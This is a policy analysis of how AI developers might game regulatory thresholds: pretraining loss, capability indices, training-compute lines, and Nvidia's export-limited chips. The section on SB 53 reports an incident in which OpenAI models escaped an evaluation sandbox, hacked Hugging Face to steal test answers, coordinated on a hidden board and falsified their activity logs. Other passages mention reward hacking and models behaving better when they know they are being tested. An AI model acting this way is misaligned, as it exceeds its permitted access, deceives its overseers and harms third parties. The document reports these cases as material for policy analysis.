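Companies also volunteer unflattering information. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had once run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz criticises much of the report but credits the company with revealing a good deal that it didn't have to. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not.

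Sometimes a company can't give a clear answer about a model's capabilities because its tests have become too easy. A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it no longer shows how much better one is than another. METR measures software ability by a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that the testers often had to guess how long a human would need for them.

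If a law set a threshold at 24 hours, METR's central estimate of 12 hours would put Opus 4.6 well below it, but the data couldn't rule out that the model was far above it. A developer that reported only "12 hours" would be quoting METR accurately, but readers wouldn't know how uncertain the estimate was.

The problem has persisted since March. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Saturation also makes selective reporting harder to catch, because a wide range of honest estimates gives a company more figures to choose from.

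### What METR could not publish

METR has probably seen more of a developer's internal evidence than any other outsider that has published its findings. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models.

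METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On AECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anybody who wanted a result above or below two could therefore have found a defensible method that produced it.

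But METR did not rely only on the index, and readers can't see much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

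METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Two weeks earlier, it had published another review under weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a company with a veto could let favourable reviews appear and stop the others, and the public might never hear about the ones it stopped.

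Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible. A more efficient training method would be valuable to its competitors, and publishing it could speed up the development that worries METR. But secrecy can also leave the public without the most important evidence. When Claude Mythos Preview proved far more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that its interviews with the people involved were its most direct evidence for this, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. Outsiders can't tell from such a statement whether the hidden evidence is as strong as the company believes.

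The redactions in the November assessment clearly didn't hide an unwelcome conclusion, because METR was able to publish its answer of about two, which was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own "not yet". The assessment protects less well against missing evidence. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models itself. If Anthropic had skipped an important test or run it with little effort, METR would have had no score of its own to compare with the official one.

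## Would pretraining loss be harder to game?

A capability score depends on how hard the testers try. Pretraining loss, a language model's average error in predicting text, depends less on this effort because the test involves no tools, repeated attempts or written-out reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared limits. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. Kaplan's case is strong, but the measure he would add can also be gamed.

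### How developers calculate it

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins. They run the model through text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the rest: take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. For n tokens,

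loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Suppose the text is the code fragment "for i in range". After "for", the model gives "i" a probability of 25%, then gives "in" 80% and "range" 50%. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

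A better model has a lower loss, so a model would cross a limit when its loss fell below it. A developer would game the limit by making the loss look higher than it is.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects gains from better data and algorithms. Kaplan agrees that loss now tracks ability much better than total compute does, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post.

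### Pachocki's proposal

As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Pachocki's reasons, according to 机器之心, are that loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks. It may also warn of abilities that nobody has tested yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky. Pachocki had described a related worry in September, in *An Alien Mind* (2026). OpenAI looks for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that its models write out, but models with better pretraining can do more without written reasoning.

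OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), reports that OpenAI measured them all on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI used private code because public test questions often appear in training data, so a good score may only show that a model has memorized the answers.

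overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model. Most of this rise was recent. Cotra and colleagues calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since February.

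The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

It is also unclear where a limit should go. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At this year's pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in under three months. But the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If he is right, a limit can mark when to stop and check a model, but it can't separate safe models from dangerous ones.

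### What loss leaves out

Kaplan objects that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 and the Japanese summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give his figures. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite index. The last column gives public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* for comparison, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

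| Model | Loss, in the developer's own units | AECI | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed reference point) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024, also called 3.6) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |
| GPT-4o (public score for May 2024) | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
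| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

On AECI, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

The public scores support Kaplan, since the ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap. The improvement in the October 2024 Sonnet is less certain, because its range includes 130. Loss is still quite informative about progress over longer periods. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 while its index rose from 140.5 to 179.4.

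*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that laws built around larger pretraining runs would miss progress made by other means. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both. If so, a limit on pretraining loss would have missed two of the biggest recent accelerations.

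### Pushing effort into reinforcement learning

A company that reached a limit on pretraining loss could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning while still reporting its loss accurately. Kaplan expects companies to start from smaller, cheaper pretrained models and do much more training afterwards. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, after the official loss measurement.

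Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous than letting pretraining continue. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task. As evidence that strong pretraining helps, he cites misalignment scores for four Claude models that went through later training in the same batch. Lower scores are better, and they fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the most capable.

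This support is weak because Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies the pretrained model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that more reinforcement learning makes a given model worse. Pachocki's worry supports the opposite conclusion. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, but expects the models that monitor them to improve as well.

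### Raising the loss on purpose

A developer can also make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. 机器之心 reports several methods from Kaplan's post:

- **Change the end of pretraining.** Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end, which lowers the loss. A developer could do less of this before the measurement.
- **Train for something else as well.** The model could learn other goals alongside predicting the next token, or use text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps. Diffusion models usually give only an upper bound on the loss.
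- **Let the test format drift.** A model predicts text less well if its layout differs from what the model saw in training.

None of these requires a false statement, and a developer might have an innocent reason for any of them. They also cost almost nothing commercially, because customers don't pay for low loss. The faster loss is falling, the less a developer gains from them. A shift of 0.01 equaled more than five months of OpenAI's progress before 2026, but only about three weeks at this year's pace.

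### Comparing two companies

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 is less than a third of GPT-4o's 0.904, but this doesn't mean Claude is three times better at predicting text. Some text, such as repetitive code, is much easier to predict, so the choice of text affects the loss.

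Loss per token is hard to compare between models because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of English, roughly 1,000 characters. One splits them into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token. The other uses 200 longer tokens and has a loss of 1.00 per token. Both have a total loss of 200, so they gave the whole passage the same probability, but the second appears 25% worse. Developers could therefore raise their loss per token by using longer tokens. Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes this effect, giving 0.2 for both models. The problem can also affect a single company's curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer, the program that splits the text, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

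An independent body could test every model on the same secret collection of text, in the same format, and measure loss per byte. Secrecy would make it harder for a developer to keep its loss high by leaving similar text out of pretraining and adding it later. Developers would have less reason to train on the test itself, which is the usual worry, because memorising the text would lower the loss and bring them closer to the limit.

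The independent body would still have to decide which version of the model counts as pretrained, and it could not stop a company from shifting some of its training to after that point. It would also need the model's exact probabilities, which companies may not want to hand over. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of staff, who could run the test inside the company. The test text would also become outdated, and results on new text would not be comparable with those of earlier models unless the body tested some models on both sets.

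### A composite index as the line

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Unlike pretraining loss, the index reflects gains from reinforcement learning.

An average of many tests is harder to move than a single test. If 20 tests counted equally, a drop of 10 points on one would lower the average by only half a point. A narrower measure is easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's time-horizon tasks are public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps by accident.

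The protection is weakest for the most capable models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation, explains that most benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview and that different reasonable selections of tests would make it look stronger or weaker. When only a few hard tests can tell the best models apart, whoever chooses those tests can strongly influence the score. An index of general ability could also miss a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task.

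Kaplan argues that a developer can make its index score look lower only by selling a worse product, which would lose it customers, or by lying, which auditors could detect. But a developer can also lower the score by putting less effort into testing the model. AECI already mixes levels of effort, because Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 is therefore not strictly comparable with Fable 5.2's 179.4. The risk of losing customers also doesn't apply to unreleased models, such as the one that scored 186.3 inside Anthropic in November.

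Small differences in effort matter because the index is imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a range from 149 to 157. If the threshold were 155, an honest tester couldn't be sure whether the model was above it.

Kaplan would not rely on the index alone. He would also keep loss as an early warning and track whether models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Similarly, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give monitoring and AI's share of the development work at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

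### What each company stands to gain

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the losses shows competitors how far along OpenAI is. A limit near 0.7 would also restrict OpenAI soon if its recent progress continued. But the limit would not restrict reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 show how much a company can improve its models that way without lowering their pretraining loss.

Anthropic has reason to dislike a limit on pretraining, since its loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.225 in November. Kaplan's argument that stronger pretraining makes models easier to align also supports what Anthropic is already doing. But the company had announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A shared limit on AECI would probably stop Anthropic before OpenAI, if the scores are roughly right. However, Anthropic runs that index, so an outside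 body would need to take over choosing its tests and settings before rivals could trust it.

Outsiders mostly welcomed the figures, whatever they thought of the limit. Cotra called loss a natural measure to track and set limits on. Mowshowitz considers it useful but says it misses at least half the picture. He also urged Anthropic to publish its own losses, and the company did so four days later. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that similar figures were among the evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment.

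A company can also check a model's pretraining loss before it starts reinforcement learning, but it gets a meaningful index score only once the model is mostly finished and its own researchers want to use it.

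## Have AI companies been seen to fit products under a line?

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers train on, has openly fitted products under regulatory limits more than once. Since October 2022, the US government has used numerical limits to decide which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, so anyone can compare them with the limits.

### Chips made to measure

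The first rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports. A chip needed a licence if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance means trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,832. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, so the score is the same.

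The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip that fell short on one was exempt. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, essentially the same chip with its links slowed to 400. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Nvidia said that the A800 passed the government's test and that buyers could not program it to exceed the limit.

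Slower links between chips make it harder to train one model across thousands of them, but each chip calculates as fast as before. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and wrote its own communication code to work around the slow links. This took some extra engineering, but DeepSeek still built a leading model despite the rule.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test. It kept processing performance and added performance density, which is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers couldn't simply combine many smaller chips. A data-centre chip now needed a licence, or at least advance notice to the government, in any of these cases:

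- performance of 4,800 or more;
- performance of 2,400 or more, with a density of at least 1.6;
- performance of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2.

Within weeks, details emerged of three new Nvidia chips for China. The H20 had a performance of 2,368, which is 1.3% under the 2,400 limit. The L20's performance was over 1,600, but its density was 3.14, about 2% under the 3.2 limit. The L2's performance was 1,544, which is under 1,600.

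| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Caught by the 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | Under the 2022 link limit; caught in 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Caught by the 2022 rule |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Under the 2022 link limit; caught in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Under the 2023 limits; licence needed from April 2025 |
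| L20 | 1,912 | 64 | 864 | Under the 2023 density limit |
| L2 | 1,544 | 64 | 300 | Under the 2023 performance limit |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Eligible for case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The H20 is harder to judge than the H800 because Nvidia cut its calculating speed, which the government measured, but not specifications the government didn't measure, such as memory speed. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the calculating speed of one H100, so the chip was much weaker for training large models. But its memory was 19% faster than the H100's, which made it good at running models. A chip that generates text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. This soon became more important with reasoning models, which generate a great deal of text both in use and during reinforcement learning.

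Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI in China, she would control it the next day. The government did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, this time because of the chip's memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer, the government agreed to grant licences for H20 sales.

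In January 2026 the bureau moved to case-by-case review for chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a performance of about 20,900, but its closeness to the line isn't evidence of gaming, because AMD launched the chip in 2024, before the line was set. The government must have fitted the line to the chip.

Nvidia had an unusually strong reason to respond. China brought in about $17 billion, or 13% of Nvidia's revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Few AI developers risk losing close to that much by crossing 10^25 FLOP.

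### Looking for a cluster of models

Detecting bunching just below the European line of 10^25 FLOP requires knowing how many models would be there without the line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give a way to estimate this from Epoch AI's database of notable models. They found that models ten times larger received, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute. Each of those models also takes ten times as much compute to train, so every tenfold range of training compute should contain about the same number of models.

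In April 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two of those with more than 10^26, leaving about 28 in between. If the tenfold range below 10^25 also held 28 models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the slice from 9 × 10^24 to 10^25 would cover 4.6% of that range and contain 1.3 models on average. Four or more models would fall there by chance about 4% of the time. A handful of evasive developers could therefore barely be detectable in such data, if outsiders knew exactly how much compute each model had used.

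Outside estimates of training compute are too imprecise to reveal a cluster of models just under a line at 10^25 operations. Many developers publish no total, and Erben and colleagues showed that an outsider who knows only the chips and the dates can be wrong by a factor of three. If ten developers all stopped at 9.5 × 10^24, and about a third of outside estimates were off by more than a factor of two, then on average fewer than one of the ten estimates would fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25, and almost five would fall above the line.

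Epoch AI's database also leaves out models that aren't notable, but this is a smaller problem here than undisclosed compute. A model can qualify as notable if it costs more than $1 million to train, and a run near 10^25 FLOP costs far more than that. Developers' notifications to the AI Office don't solve the problem either, because they cover models above the line and the suspicious ones are below it.

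Another approach is to check whether fewer models cross the line than expected. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They mention that the rules might discourage companies from releasing such models. But even if a third of those 165 stayed below the line, the remaining 110 would still be within the forecast range.

For open-weight models, outsiders can often do the sum themselves. Alibaba published the sizes and token counts of three successive large Qwen models:

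| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |

Qwen3's sparse design, which saves money with or without a rule, probably explains why Alibaba used 40% less compute to train it than Qwen2.5. The drop could look like gaming because compute had been climbing towards the European line and fell a few months before the duties began in August 2025. But Alibaba could have trained Qwen2.5 on almost 23 trillion tokens before reaching the line, so 18 trillion is an odd place to stop for a company aiming just below it. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are further below the line, at about a third of it.

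### Anthropic's statements about 10^26

Anthropic has twice given outsiders a rough idea of its training compute. The first time, it corrected Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, after he described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of models above 10^26 FLOP. In a March 2025 note reproduced by Willison (2025), Mollick wrote that Anthropic had contacted him to say that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

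The cost is consistent with the claim, since $30 million to $50 million buys between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations on H100s at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. That would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet well over the European threshold and well under the American one. When the model came out, President Trump had already revoked the order that contained the 10^26 figure, and California had not yet passed SB 53.

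The second statement came in December 2026, with Kaplan's post on pretraining loss. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic said that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many considerably less. On X, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that these were most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, and that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. McCandlish credited better algorithms and said that Anthropic supports a lower compute threshold.

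This surprised people who follow the subject closely. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from hardware and prices, revised a guess about the Opus 4 series. He went from 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, to 450 billion and 60, which comes to 7.3 × 10^25. Because of one sentence from the company, his estimate fell by a factor of four, from above California's line to below it.

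The word "most" allows for exceptions, which could include the most important models. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Forecasting AI Futures cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10^27 for Mythos, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. Anthropic has given no totals for individual models.

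It also hasn't explained in any detail how it counts synthetic data or attempts in reinforcement learning. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, a model below the line got some of its ability from one that may be above it, and a count that leaves out Mythos 5 would not show this.

This may not be gaming, although the timing could look suspicious because 2026 was the first year in which SB 53 applied. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 2 to 4 × 10^25 operations, models that took up to 10^26 may well have used more compute than their predecessor. A company avoiding the threshold would also want to stay close to it, because using less compute sacrifices some capability, and Anthropic describes many of its models as far below it.

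Anthropic also has little to gain from keeping models under the line. One model above 10^26 is enough to make it a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. Keeping its other models under the line would spare it only the duties attached to each frontier model, such as the transparency report at release. Its support for a lower line is also evidence against gaming, but weak evidence, because Anthropic already does most of what the law requires. A lower line would add little to its obligations and would reach more of its rivals.

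### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, disclosed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems within hours. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. They found a flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

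SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The reporting rules have their own threshold, separate from the 10^26 line. It depends on what happened rather than on how the developer trained the model.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the incidents that count under the law. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. Others are tampering with a model in a way that causes serious harm, and loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage. Stealing some test answers falls well short of all of these.

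The remaining category, a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards, comes much closer to covering the hack. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board, that 700 joined the attack, and that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED reads this as excluding OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. The law also requires the behaviour to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. State officials evidently didn't think the hack qualified.

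The compute threshold could also have kept the law from covering this hack, since the reporting duty concerns frontier models. In the wording reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a partly trained model that hasn't yet used that much is arguably not covered. OpenAI has not published the compute used for either model. But neither KQED nor Mission Local mentions compute as a reason the law didn't apply, and the definition of an incident was enough to exclude the hack however much compute the models had used.

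A remark at the same hearing makes this a little less clear. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes this to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If Bauer-Kahan meant compute, the remark is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that two public models had already exceeded 10^26 by April 2025. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

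The gap dates from the drafting of the law, when legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked in August for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI wanted a narrow definition, limited to conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. In November the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

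Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned its test to take advantage of the exclusion for evaluations. But a developer that wanted to avoid disclosing incidents could label more of its internal work as evaluation, which would cost far less than retraining a model to stay under a compute threshold.

### Telling gaming from efficiency

A cluster of models just under a threshold would be a reason to investigate, but a model can end up there by accident as training methods improve. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. An equally capable model would then take about 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold.

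A change of plan after a law passed would be stronger evidence. Nvidia slowed the A100's links weeks after the first rule. When the government changed what it measured, Nvidia restored full link speed and cut processing performance instead. Efficiency can't explain why a company would deliberately slow down a finished chip.

No AI developer is publicly known to have cut a planned training run to stay under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Nesov expects the pretraining run that Anthropic postponed in November to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times California's 10^26 threshold. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but it released GPT-5 before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and the compute saved through reasoning training is enough to explain the drop.

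Internal documents, such as a memo that gives a legal threshold as the reason for a training budget, could settle whether a company deliberately kept a product under a line, but none have become public. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face hack but has no obvious reason to ask, as part of that inquiry, how OpenAI chose the size of its training runs.

This lack of evidence is fairly reassuring about the leading companies, which are far above the lines. It is much less reassuring about smaller developers with more reason to stay below the lines, because outsiders could not detect a cut from 1.5 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24.

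## Which rule designs reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

A developer that trims a training run or counts it differently to stay under a threshold currently risks little, because outsiders can't see the change. Lawmakers can redesign the rule so that developers gain less by doing this, or check developers' numbers so that doing it is riskier.

### A lower compute line

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that US federal duties should start at 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's. A leading company would find it harder to stay under the lower threshold. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, so a strong model can fit under California's threshold. A company that kept its models under 10^25 would probably fall behind the frontier.

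Lowering a compute threshold gives smaller developers more reason to stay below it, and for them the duties cost more relative to what a bigger model earns. In the earlier worked example, a developer planning to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be unaffected by a threshold of 10^26 but would stop short of one at 10^25.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is far too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued on November 30 that the leading models are about 100 times above it, at roughly 10^27, and that it would burden small firms with costs that rich laboratories can absorb. In October he had warned that a draft bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill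 Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The factor of 100 applies only to the largest models. For most of this year's Claude models, the gap is at most a factor of ten. More importantly, Anthropic's June framework applies only to developers that, besides passing the compute threshold, earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in sales and a modest research budget would be exempt. The objection is stronger in the long run, which may be why Sacks wrote "eventually", because training gets cheaper every year and, if the industry keeps growing, more companies will meet the financial criteria too.

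### Duties that rise in steps

If a small step across a line brings the whole burden at once, lawmakers can spread the burden over several lines. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, has three tiers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out, with the money counted over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
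|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release, incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

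Suppose the regulator in the worked example splits the $20 million burden into four charges of $5 million, at T, 2T, 4T and 8T. A developer then stops short of a step only if its best plan is less than about 1.5 times that step, compared with 2.3 times under the single threshold. More developers stop short in total because there are four steps, but each avoids only a quarter of the duties.

The drawback is weaker oversight of developers in the middle of the range. A developer at 3.5T would have borne the full $20 million under the single threshold and now bears half. Some duties are also hard to impose in steps. A regulator can raise fees or the frequency of audits gradually, but a partial incident report is of little use.

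### "Any of" and "all of"

A rule with several indicators can be easier or harder to escape than a rule with one, depending on how the indicators are combined. Suppose avoiding the duties is worth $20 million to a developer, and getting under the threshold would cost it $15 million for compute, $5 million for revenue and $8 million for research spending (all invented figures). If the law covers only developers above all three thresholds, the developer can escape by lowering its revenue, for $5 million. If the law covers developers above any one of them, it would have to lower all three numbers, which would cost $28 million, so it complies.

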